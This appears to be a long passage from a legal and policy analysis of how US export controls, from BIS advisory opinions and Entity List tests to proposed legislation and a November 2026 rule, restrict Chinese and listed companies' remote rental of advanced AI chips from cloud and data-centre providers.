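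BIS has since extended the headquarters test to people who use chips remotely. Its January 2026 policy on chips for China requires licence applicants to list remote users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or one of seven other places, including Russia and Iran (BIS, 2026). The remote access rule of November 2026 uses the same test to determine whose computing counts towards its limit.

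The test's strength is that it covers companies BIS has never listed, so the administration can't exempt DeepSeek by not listing it. It also covers a new subsidiary abroad from the day it opens.

However, the test ignores what a company has done. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same licence requirement for the same chip, so officials can distinguish between them only when deciding whether to grant a licence. This is easier to defend for a narrow class of chips than for everything subject to the EAR, where it would be close to an embargo. The test also misses companies on the Entity List that are based elsewhere, and a company might escape it by moving its headquarters and restructuring its ownership.

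"Ultimate parent" is hard to apply because the May guidance gives no percentage at which an owner becomes a parent. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns their customers, but that may not settle the question. If the two listed firms that own 30 and 25 percent of the Singapore company are both Chinese, Chinese firms own most of it, but neither firm has a majority or is obviously its parent. For the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects checks on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in D:5 countries or Macau. Those checks should reveal the two stakes, but someone still has to decide whether they matter.

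### The same customers under each test

The table applies the tests to several customers. The ownership column shows what the result would be if the suspended rule were in force. The headquarters column applies only to advanced chips and equipment containing them.

| Customer | Named on the list? | At least half owned by listed companies? | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
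| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a listed Chinese company | No | Yes | Yes, if that company has no foreign parent |
| Singapore company in which two listed Chinese firms own 30 and 25 percent | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The same company, with the 55 percent in a holding company that the two firms half own | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The same, but the two firms own 49 percent of the holding company and a Singapore investor owns 51 percent | No | No | Probably not |
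| Chinese AI developer with no listing and no listed owners | No | No | Yes |
| Unlisted Chinese parent of a listed Singapore subsidiary | No | No | Yes |
| Listed Singapore company with only unlisted Singaporean owners | Yes | No | No |

Alibaba is an example of an unlisted Chinese parent company. The ownership rule extends restrictions only from an owner to the companies it owns, so the listing of its subsidiary Apex would not affect Alibaba or its other subsidiaries even if the rule were reinstated.

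None of these tests depends directly on who runs a company. ArentFox Schiff reported that BIS confirmed in 2025 that the ownership rule does not cover a company if listed firms control it but own less than half of it. A listed firm could hold 40 percent of a company, fill most of its board and choose its chief executive, and the company would remain unrestricted as long as it was not acting as a front. A joint venture would be restricted if a listed firm owned half of it, even if an American partner made every decision. BIS partly recognised this problem when the rule began by giving many joint ventures with American or allied companies about 60 days' grace.

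A control test would cover both cases but be much harder to apply. Share registers at least show percentages, but an exporter may never see the side agreements, loans and family ties through which one company directs another. A fixed percentage is probably the better basis for an automatic rule, provided that BIS keeps naming companies that arrange their shareholdings to stay just below the threshold. The committee kept the power to name such companies under the 2025 rule.

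Control matters more for rented compute than for most goods. If a company can give orders to a provider's customer, it can run its own programs through that customer's account, even if it owns no shares in the customer.

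## Is renting out computing power an export?

Until November 2026, a provider could usually rent advanced chips to a listed company openly, under the company's own name, without applying to BIS. The Entity List restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, meaning goods, software and technology. The argument is that a customer who uses chips over a network receives no item, because the chips stay in the provider's building. Renting to a listed company would therefore need no licence, however broad the company's entry on the list.

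The remote access rule of November 2026 has weakened this argument. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position but does not entirely overturn it. The argument still matters for small rentals and for listed companies whose headquarters and owners are outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

Nobody seriously disputes that the Entity List's licence requirements apply to items. It is less certain that a customer who rents computing power remotely receives no item, a claim that rests largely on three letters from BIS.

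### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company's question about its own circumstances. In October 2008 a company asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, which spreads a customer's work over loosely connected machines in different places. The company said that customers stored data or ran pre-determined programs on computers they reached over the internet. Customers first had to download some software, which was generally open source, and the provider could not see which applications they ran.

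BIS (2009) said that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The company had also asked who is responsible when a customer sends data, including the results of its computing, out of the cloud. BIS said the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data. But BIS also said a user outside the United States cannot be the exporter, since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The letter therefore leaves it unclear who, if anyone, has to apply for a licence when a foreign customer downloads its results from an American server.

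The second letter, which BIS's *Advisory Opinions* dates to 11 January 2011, dealt with deemed exports, specifically the concern that foreign administrators maintaining servers in the United States might see customers' controlled technical data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), BIS relied on its 2009 answer and reasoned that since the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, it did not need deemed export licences for its foreign administrators.

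The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), was about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. BIS reasoned that a foreign user of an American server sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States, even where sending them a copy would have needed a licence. BIS warned that technology might still be exported in the process.

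DeButts (2014) thought the third letter completed the guidance for companies selling online software abroad. Others were less satisfied. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found it "a bit at odds" with normal export law that only the customer could be liable. Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011) pointed out that the first two letters covered "a limited range of scenarios" and left users responsible for compliance. BIS itself ended the 2009 letter by warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. The facts are very different when a provider builds a cluster for one AI developer, knows what the developer is training and helps to keep the job running.

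### Software and advice that reach the customer

Companies that rent out computing power often send the customer something as well, such as a private manual or a program for managing jobs. Their engineers may also explain how to split a large training run across thousands of chips. BIS said in 2009 that sending software subject to the EAR is an export even if the computing itself is not. It treated unpublished instructions and consulting the same way, classing them as technology.

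Customers may receive software without noticing. The National Law Review described cloud platforms that load code into the memory of the user's computer to make the service faster. Loading code this way also counts as sending software.

Much ordinary commercial software is classified as EAR99, so a download that needs no licence for most customers in China can need one for a listed company. A provider can avoid this requirement by giving listed customers only published software and public documentation. The popular tools for training AI models are mostly open source, so a careful provider can still rent out the chips.

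### Buying chips for a listed customer

Suppose a Malaysian provider orders ten thousand chips because a listed company has signed a contract to use them. Even if the rental is a service, the shipment of chips to Malaysia is an export. The listed company is not the buyer or the recipient, so whether it is a party to that shipment depends on whether it is the end user.

The listed company uses the chips, and everyone involved knew that it would. BIS has also begun to use language that fits this view. Its January 2026 policy on chips for China uses the term "remote end users" for the remote customers whom applicants must list. The recipient of the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and BIS gave parties restricted under part 744, which includes the Entity List, as an example of whom to keep out.

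But the EAR defines an end user as a party that both receives and uses an item, and a company that only logs in has not obviously received a chip. The January conditions apply to particular licences and did not change the general definition. They may even suggest that BIS thought it needed a special condition to stop listed companies from using those chips.

The 2014 letter also supports the provider's position. BIS said a supplier could send restricted encryption software to a non-government company in most countries so that the company could set up a cloud storefront. If government end users then used the software there, "no reexport of the software would take place". BIS found no reexport to the governments even though it called them end users. A chip seller could reasonably have applied the same reasoning to a data centre.

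On balance, the provider had the better argument before November 2026 if it was a real business buying chips for itself. Its argument would be much weaker if the listed company had chosen the chips, paid for them in advance and could take them away later. In that case the listed company might be the true buyer and the provider its agent, and the ordinary rules against supplying a listed company through a front would apply.

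### Reserving a whole cluster for years

In the 2009 letter, BIS also considered licence exception APP, which covered exports of powerful computers to many countries. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing the machines "either physically or computationally". Long before AI chips became a concern, BIS was thus restricting remote use as a condition of exporting the computer.

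BIS said this condition still applied after a computer went to a cloud provider, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR. It made an exception for clouds in which a customer's work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which ones are running it. Enforcing the condition there would have been impractical and would have affected computers exported without the condition.

That reason does not apply to a customer with a dedicated cluster. If an AI developer reserves a specific hall of servers for three years, the provider knows exactly which chips the developer is using. Three years may also cover most of the time the chips are worth using for frontier work, so the developer gets much of what it would have got by buying them.

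A provider of remote computing normally keeps the keys, replaces broken parts and can disconnect the customer. An equipment lease that let the developer install its own staff and move the servers would look much more like a transfer of goods. BIS's three letters contain no test for the cases in between based on the length of a contract or the share of a data centre that one customer takes, and they do not settle the status of a long exclusive reservation, which is probably the hardest case for the claim that a remote customer receives nothing.

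### Section 744.6 and the guidance of May 2025

Some services need a licence even if nobody exports an item. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts how "US persons" may support certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence uses. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States.

BIS told the company in 2009 that the section applied to cloud providers. At that time, it covered services that directly assisted missile work in certain countries, or chemical and biological weapons work anywhere. BIS later added support for military-intelligence uses and users in China, Russia and several other countries. An American provider that knows a customer is designing a missile on its servers must therefore get a licence, whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. A listed company training a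 shopping assistant may fall outside the section.

The section is hard to apply to rented computing because the provider must know about the use, and a provider that cannot see its customers' programs will seldom know, even under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge.

CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), an analysis that Georgetown University's CSET published in full, found that the EAR's controls on US persons were its only legal basis for restricting cloud services to Chinese users in general. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person, although any Americans among its staff and directors are. The analysis advised against extending the US-person controls to all advanced computing for China. CSET warned that foreign providers might simply take Americans off their China sales teams, and that American companies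 would bear most of the burden because no other country had equivalent controls.

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The statement concerns models trained for companies headquartered in Macau or the D:5 countries. It describes three situations that may require a licence if the people involved know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter may need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train such a model. A provider that already has the chips may need one to start using them for this purpose, because a change in use can count as an in-country transfer. A US person may need one to help with the training.

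BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they used nothing subject to the EAR. The guidance created no new requirement but applied existing controls on weapons and military intelligence to AI training. It showed how BIS could restrict the rental of computing power by controlling the chips used to provide it. In 2026, Baker McKenzie advised data-centre operators to keep checking the guidance as they took on customers or added capacity.

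### Does the 2018 Act cover remote access?

BIS can revise an advisory opinion, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, as well as US persons' activities connected with certain weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. The Act does not list remote access as a separate category, so people disagree about whether BIS could require a licence for the rental itself.

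The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS's authority over cloud services is unclear and that Congress should settle the matter. It notes that BIS has not interpreted its powers as covering these services. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* also finds that BIS lacks a clear legal framework for cloud access to AI chips.

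CSET read the existing law more broadly. It thought BIS "arguably" had authority to stop US persons from providing services with advanced chips to anyone in China. A December 2022 law strengthened the case by adding support for foreign military, security or intelligence services to the activities BIS may restrict. To cover every Chinese customer, BIS would still have to argue that ordinary commercial computing is closely enough connected with those foreign services.

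BIS avoided much of this difficulty in November 2026 by controlling the supply of chips to data centres instead of the rental itself. This approach is easier to defend because the Act expressly covers items and changes in their end use. Its application is least certain for chips already in a data centre. If the operator rents them to a new customer, BIS has to treat that as a change in the chips' use, although the operator is still renting out computing power as before.

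The same approach leaves a gap inside the United States. Selling chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, even if a Chinese company owns the data centre, as CSET pointed out with the example of Alibaba Cloud. The chips also stay in the United States when a foreign customer uses them from abroad. To control that rental, BIS would have to use its powers over US persons or get new powers.

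A court might not resolve the dispute soon. A provider that sued would face the same limits on judicial review as a listed company, and the Act's unclear wording makes it harder to show that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS control remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then write rules requiring licences for access over a network and penalise people who provided it without one. The bill itself would not ban any particular rental.

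The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate's separate bill, S. 3519, was in committee when IAPS analysed it. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The two texts differ mainly in which services they cover. The Senate text takes its definition of infrastructure services from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts cloud services by how much the provider manages for the customer. The table is based on IAPS's reading of the bills.

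| Type of service | What the customer gets | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Raw computing power on which it runs its own software | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | Tools for building or training its own programs, on machines the provider manages | Not covered | Apparently covered |
| Software | A finished application, such as an AI model it can query | Not covered | Apparently covered |

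Under the Senate text, BIS could restrict a Chinese developer from renting bare servers to train a model, but might not be able to restrict it from using a managed training service on the same chips. IAPS recommends that the text also cover platform services. This seems sensible, since both methods could use the same amount of computing and produce the same model.

The Senate text is also limited to items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced chips but not EAR99 goods. It applies to "foreign persons of concern", who include the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and entities located or headquartered in those countries. The term also covers Hong Kong and Macau. The bill could therefore miss a company on the Entity List that is based in Singapore, but it would cover an unlisted company in Beijing.

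Including software services, as the House text seems to do, could give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models. The issue arose in a 2026 dispute, when the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls on military intelligence and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. IAPS could not tell whether that included letting someone use a model online without sending them its weights. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests that it read the Commerce Secretary's letter broadly, but the reasoning in BIS's 2014 letter suggests that online use would not be covered.

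American Action Forum feared that an earlier version of the bill would require universities to get licences for foreign students to use AI chips and cloud services. The Senate's narrower definitions partly address this concern, but they might still cover a student who is subject to China's jurisdiction. Much would depend on the rules BIS wrote afterwards.

The Cloud Security Act is a separate, more modest proposal that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS (2026) in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. IANS reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June. Gottheimer said China was "simply renting what they can't buy".

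### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Members of Congress who call remote access a loophole imply that it was lawful. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) uses the same word in reporting the new rule and the suspicion that Megaspeed had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. BIS describes the earlier law as stricter than "loophole" implies.

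In the introduction to the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says the existing headquarters requirement applies to advanced chips supplied "for" the companies concerned. If "for" covers chips that a Malaysian data centre buys so that a Chinese customer can use them remotely, suppliers may have been breaking the law since the requirement began in November 2023. If it covers only chips that the Chinese company or its subsidiary receives, most such remote-use deployments needed no licence on this ground.

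Morrison Foerster describe the rule's assertions about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". Providers have good grounds for contesting the wider reading. BIS had said since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR, and confirmed its reasoning in 2014. Wiley states that American export controls did not bar data centres from providing access to computing capacity before the new rule. The May 2025 guidance also helps the providers, because BIS limited it to models for weapons or military intelligence. If every chip bought for a Chinese customer's remote use had already needed a licence, BIS would have had little reason to single out those uses.

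BIS can reply that its letters were about selling a service, while the headquarters requirement is about shipping chips. That distinction is real, and a seller who knew that a whole shipment was for one Chinese customer would be unwise to ignore it. But BIS stated this reading only in 2026, so it is a weak basis for punishing people who relied on the earlier letters, especially when their circumstances were similar to those in the letters.

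BIS's May 2026 guidance temporarily allowed operators to keep using existing chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, this permission extended to data centres that may have received the chips without a valid licence. But it covered only "bona fide operators", a term that Baker McKenzie noted BIS did not define. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, interpreted as a possible sign of closer attention from enforcers.

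Under the November rule, data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to the covered companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". To apply, an operator has to describe the arrangement to the same bureau that may consider the original shipment of the chips illegal.

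## Ways to write a limit on computing power for listed companies

In 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended changing the EAR to require a licence for "the provision of above-threshold compute to entities on the Entity List" in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. This would restrict only listed companies that rent a large amount of computing power, whereas the remote access rule of November 2026 restricts computing for companies headquartered in certain countries.

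### What Egan and Heim proposed

The recommendation takes up only a few lines of a paper mainly about know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which providers use to identify their customers. The threshold would be a total number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, then one of the leading models, so that the rules would affect only a handful of customers.

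The proposal would restrict only those on the Entity List. Providers would identify every customer above the threshold and report those that showed certain warning signs, such as close ties to a country of concern or funding from an unclear source. Officials would learn how much American compute Chinese developers were using, and could add restrictions if they found a danger.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2023 would have gone much further by prohibiting support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim thought that a blanket ban would make American cloud and chip companies lose part of their market and push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or providers elsewhere. They also thought it would give up the main advantage of renting out chips over selling them, which is that a provider knows how much each customer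 is using and can cut off the service at any time. A few advanced chips in China are harmless by themselves, but a buyer can combine them with thousands of others, and the United States cannot take them back.

This argument works better for the chips than for what the customer makes with them. A provider can end a rental in minutes, but it can't take back a model that the customer has trained and downloaded. The licence requirement therefore has to apply before a large training run begins, or at least early in it.

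The licence requirement also depends on the KYC scheme. A provider can easily look up which companies are on the Entity List, but it may not know that its customer is one of them. CSET made a similar point about controls on cloud services in general. If providers have no duty to collect information about their customers, they are liable only when BIS finds out afterwards that they knew whom they were serving. Egan and Heim proposed a unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with the power to order a provider to pause or stop a service. They also wanted other governments to adopt similar rules, because customers could otherwise move to providers abroad.

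They cited a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity as the legal basis for the KYC scheme, but assumed that existing powers would be enough for the licence requirement. Given BIS's 2009 advisory opinion, that assumption is the largest gap in the proposal.

### How a conditional rule works

An ordinary Entity List entry can require a licence to supply even a single desk. Under the rule that Egan and Heim proposed, a provider would need a licence only if the customer is a listed company and the amount of computing power is above the threshold. Egan and Heim did not make the provider's knowledge a condition, but a drafter would probably add it, since the EAR's use-based controls generally depend on what the supplier knows.

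Suppose the threshold is 100 units of computing a year. An unlisted company can rent 500 units without a licence, and a listed company can rent 60. If the listed company rents 60 units from each of two providers, it has passed the threshold, but neither provider needs a licence unless it knows about the other contract. If one provider learns of the other contract in August, it needs a licence to continue from then on.

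The last condition can be met partway through a contract, if BIS lists the customer, the customer orders more capacity, or the provider discovers who is behind an account, so providers would have to keep checking after signing. But most of them would never have to apply for anything, and a listed company could still rent a few servers to run its payroll.

A threshold gives a listed company a strong reason to stay just below it or to hide part of its use. Smaller rentals can also help the company, because sending minor computing jobs abroad frees its own chips at home for training.

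### The advice BIS received

When BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it asked the public for ideas about rented computing. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) repeated their recommendation on listed companies. They now supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden had just adopted in an executive order on AI, and advised against limits on whole countries "at this stage". They also wanted providers to report every six months how much compute they supplied to each region, so that officials could see whether customers were splitting up large jobs or sending small ones abroad.

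They argued that BIS could wait to extend the limit beyond the Entity List because American developers would build the next generation of models first, so the US government would be the first to learn of any dangers. The executive order required developers to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out a model's harmful abilities. If the results were alarming, BIS could quickly extend the limit.

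President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, reported that government experts believed models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. By Heim and Egan's test, that was a reason to consider going beyond the Entity List.

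CSET (2024) answered the same request in January 2024 with two options, which BIS could also combine. The country-wide option would bar US persons from giving any user in China access to advanced AI chips through a cloud outside China. The end-user option would bar them from giving companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List access to chips of any kind. The end-user option is stricter towards listed companies than Heim and Egan's rule because it has no threshold and also covers ordinary servers.

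CSET recommended neither option. It considered Chinese-owned data centres outside China the most worrying route to advanced chips, and BIS had already restricted that route in October 2023 through the headquarters test. CSET found little public evidence that Chinese developers were training leading models on foreign clouds. Chinese law limits the data that companies can send abroad, and companies doing military work would be reluctant to trust a foreign provider with their data. CSET also expected foreign providers to take the business that American providers lost. Yotta, an Indian company, had already ordered 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

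CSET did expect the problem to grow if the chips available in China fell further behind those elsewhere. Its point about military work is a valid objection to a rule for listed companies, since BIS has listed many of them for military links, but it is weaker for a commercial developer such as Z.ai.

CSET also concluded that the United States could not control a foreign provider's services unless US persons were involved. That may be true of the services, but Yotta's chips were American products subject to the EAR, so BIS could have tried to restrict how Yotta used them.

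### Five legal routes

There are at least five ways to make a limit on computing power for listed companies legally binding. They differ mainly in whether they cover foreign providers and data centres inside the United States.

| Route | Whom it binds | Foreign providers? | Data centres in the US? | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Entity List footnote | Anyone supplying chips for use by a company with the footnote | Yes, through their chips | No | Existing powers over items |
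| Control on services by US persons | US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the US | Only where US persons take part | Yes | Existing powers, if the service supports a foreign military, security or intelligence service |
| End-use control on the chips | Anyone supplying chips while knowing of the restricted use | Yes, through their chips | No | Existing powers over items |
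| Remote access as a new category in the statute | Anyone giving the access | Probably, if their chips are subject to the EAR | Yes | An Act of Congress |
| Conditions attached to chip licences | The licence holder, and the buyer through its promises | Only those that need a licence or want an exemption | No | Existing licensing powers |

BIS would have to write a rule to go with a new footnote. The rule could treat a company with the footnote as the end user of any advanced chips it uses remotely above the threshold, even though it never receives them. A seller would then need a licence to ship chips to a data centre it knew would serve the company on that scale. This would remove much of the doubt about whether a remote customer is an end user. BIS could also give the footnote to AI developers and leave it off the entry for, say, a listed maker of drone parts.

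An end-use control would work in much the same way, but BIS would describe the restricted use in a regulation instead of marking entries one by one. BIS chose this route in November 2026. With either a footnote or an end-use control, BIS has the most power when the chips are sold and less once they are in the data centre.

Neither of these routes covers a data centre in Virginia, because nobody exports the chips. A US-person control would cover it but would miss many foreign providers. In CSET's example, a French cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia could serve a restricted Chinese customer as long as no US persons took part in the sale.

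The legal case for a US-person control is stronger for listed companies than for Chinese customers in general. BIS has listed many Chinese AI companies for helping China's military, so it already has evidence connecting them with the foreign military services covered by the December 2022 law. It may have much less evidence of this kind for a company such as Megaspeed, which it listed over chip diversion. A provider could still argue that training a listed company's shopping assistant does not support the military.

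Congress could avoid these difficulties by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but it would have to add listed companies to the Senate's version. Without a new statute, BIS could come closest to the Egan and Heim proposal by combining a control on chips for foreign data centres with a US-person control for domestic ones. These controls would still not cover some rentals, such as those from a foreign provider that already had its chips and employed no Americans.

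### Limits on customers as a condition of getting chips

BIS has the most practice with licence conditions. A data centre operator that wants advanced chips has a reason to accept limits on its customers, and BIS can tailor those limits to each operator.

In October 2024 BIS created an authorisation that let approved data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Federal Register, 2024). Data centres could apply if they were in a country for which the chips needed a licence, except countries in group D:5. The End-User Review Committee, which also runs the Entity List, decided on applications. The government of the country hosting the data centre had to give security assurances, and the applicant had to disclose its current and potential customers and any dealings with listed companies.

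BIS said it might require data centres to promise not to provide "computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". Egan and Heim had proposed a very similar limit a year earlier. Another possible condition would have barred anyone working for a company on the Entity List from using any amount of computing power. BIS did not publish the thresholds, because it meant to set the conditions in a letter to each data centre. Approved data centres had to report twice a year on their customers and what those customers were using, and to accept inspections by American officials. BIS expected only about ten applications.

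The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied similar conditions much more widely. It would have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with an exemption for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. To use the exemption, the owner of the chips would have had to promise not to rent out enough computing power to train a model using 10²⁶ operations to any company located or headquartered outside that group, unless BIS agreed. The promise depended on where the customer was based, not on whether it was on the Entity List, so it would have covered an Indian bank as well as a Chinese weapons laboratory, but not a listed company based entirely in Britain.

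Most other countries faced caps on the chips themselves. From 2025 to 2027, BIS would have presumed approval of licences only until a country had received chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Approved data centres had separate allowances, and small orders were exempt. Such a cap limits how much compute a country can rent out, but it does not stop a provider from renting all of it to one listed company.

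In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned providers that they might be liable for aiding a violation if they helped a foreign-owned customer train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer later sent the weights abroad without a licence. It advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The warning applied even when the computing took place in the United States, so controlling the finished model is another way to deal with domestic data centres. The warning lapsed with the rest of the rule.

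The January 2026 policy on chips for China addresses listed companies most directly. It covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must confirm that the chips will not be remotely accessible to companies subject to the Entity List's restrictions, military or military-intelligence users, or people under certain sanctions. The exporter must also send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures. If the exporter does not provide or commit to the required certification, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

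Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, this condition has no threshold, so using one chip for one hour would break it. If the buyer rents out the chips, it also must not give a prohibited party remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them, and it needs BIS's permission to pass the weights of such a model to a user that the licence application did not disclose. Read literally, the condition would bar a listed company's staff from using a chatbot that someone else had trained on those chips, which a chatbot provider with millions of users could hardly enforce.

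For most of 2026, a data centre in Shanghai that received H200s under this policy had to turn away every listed company, while a locally owned data centre in Malaysia could buy better chips without a licence and rent them to the same companies. BIS could impose the condition in Shanghai because the exporter needed its permission.

Making sure that the buyer keeps its promises will be harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of what exporters certify, but the chips will be in China, beyond its control. Heim and Egan preferred rented computing to chip exports for this reason.

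### A sample clause

A clause based on the Egan and Heim proposal would control the rental itself, so it would need either new legislation or the power over US persons, which would cover only American providers. It might read as follows.

> A provider must obtain a licence from BIS before giving a listed company remote access to advanced AI chips, if the provider knows that this will take the company above the threshold in any twelve-month period. A company counts as listed if listed companies own at least half of it, and its use counts towards its owners' totals. The same rule applies when the company obtains access through somebody else. BIS will review applications case by case. If BIS lists an existing customer, the provider has 30 days to apply for a licence or bring the service below the threshold.

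The drafter first has to define "provider", which could mean US persons or anyone in the world who rents out chips subject to the EAR. To cover foreign providers without new legislation, the drafter would have to replace "giving remote access" with "exporting, reexporting or transferring chips for remote use". Different companies may own and operate the chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both needed approval to gain trusted data centre status. For a limit on customers, it makes more sense to bind the company that controls the accounts, and to bind the owner only if the owner knows who the customer is.

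If "listed company" covered only the names on the Entity List, a listed developer could rent computing power through a wholly owned subsidiary. The sample clause therefore has its own ownership test, which would apply even while BIS's general ownership rule is on hold. The drafter could narrow the clause to companies with a particular Entity List footnote, or widen it to include companies on the Military End-User List, as in CSET's end-user option. A test based on where a company is headquartered would no longer tie the rule to the list.

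The drafter also has to decide which chips and services to include. The sample clause covers only advanced AI chips, so it doesn't restrict a listed company's email or accounting. "Remote access" should include managed training services as well as bare servers, as IAPS recommended for the Remote Access Security Act. Finished applications are a harder case. The AI Diffusion Rule left people free to use models online, while the January 2026 policy restricts that use for prohibited parties. It seems better to leave finished applications out, because a chatbot user has little control over the computing behind it.

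The drafter of a threshold must choose a number, a unit, and whether to count the computing power a customer actually uses or the amount it could use. Egan and Heim would add up the computing that a customer buys. The AI Diffusion Rule's test was whether the access was "sufficient to train" a large model, so an owner could break its promise by renting out a big enough cluster, even if the customer used it for something else. Counting actual use is fairer to customers, but a capacity test lets the provider check whether it would be within the limit before the work begins.

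It is better to keep "knows" in the clause and add a separate duty to identify large customers, as Egan and Heim's KYC scheme would. Removing the word would make providers liable for honest mistakes, and many would probably refuse any customer whose ownership was unclear. Without the separate duty, a provider could benefit from not looking closely at its customers, even under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge.

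Egan and Heim did not say how BIS should review applications. Under a presumption of denial, the usual policy for listed companies, the clause would come close to banning supply above the threshold. Case-by-case review fits their argument for precision better, because BIS could approve a project on condition that the provider limits the amount of computing power or reports on the customer's use.

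The grace period should be short. Heim and Egan calculated that a customer with about 48,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, about as long as the grace period BIS gave some joint ventures under its ownership rule. Even 30 days might let a customer finish a run already under way, so the drafter could require providers to stop the largest jobs immediately.

The sample clause also doesn't cover the finished model. A drafter could add a ban on handing over a model's weights if the provider supplied the computing power for it without a required licence. That would give BIS some leverage when a breach is discovered late, if the weights are still on the provider's machines.

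## The remote access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted rented computing power by controlling the supply of chips. The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, whether or not they are on the Entity List.

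Suppose a Taiwanese server maker has an order for AI servers from a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka, which rents a large cluster to an AI developer in Shanghai. The server maker now needs a US licence if it knows about the developer, even though the developer is not buying the servers and they will never go to China.

### The chips and servers covered

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the advanced chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related .z entries, and the associated software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, so a company that sells only memory needs no licence under this section, although other controls on memory still apply.

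A foreign-made product usually falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up only a small share of it. Companies that reexport or transfer chips can't use that exemption under this rule. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because an American chip stays under the control even after a foreign company has built it into its own machine. The exemption is unavailable when there is knowledge of the prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. Few AI servers would have qualified for it anyway, since the chips account for so much of the price, but without the provision a manufacturer could have tried to lower the share by selling the chips as part of a larger product.

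### What the supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence only if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of the restricted use. If the server maker first hears about the Shanghai developer in March, its January shipment was lawful, but it needs a licence for the next one.

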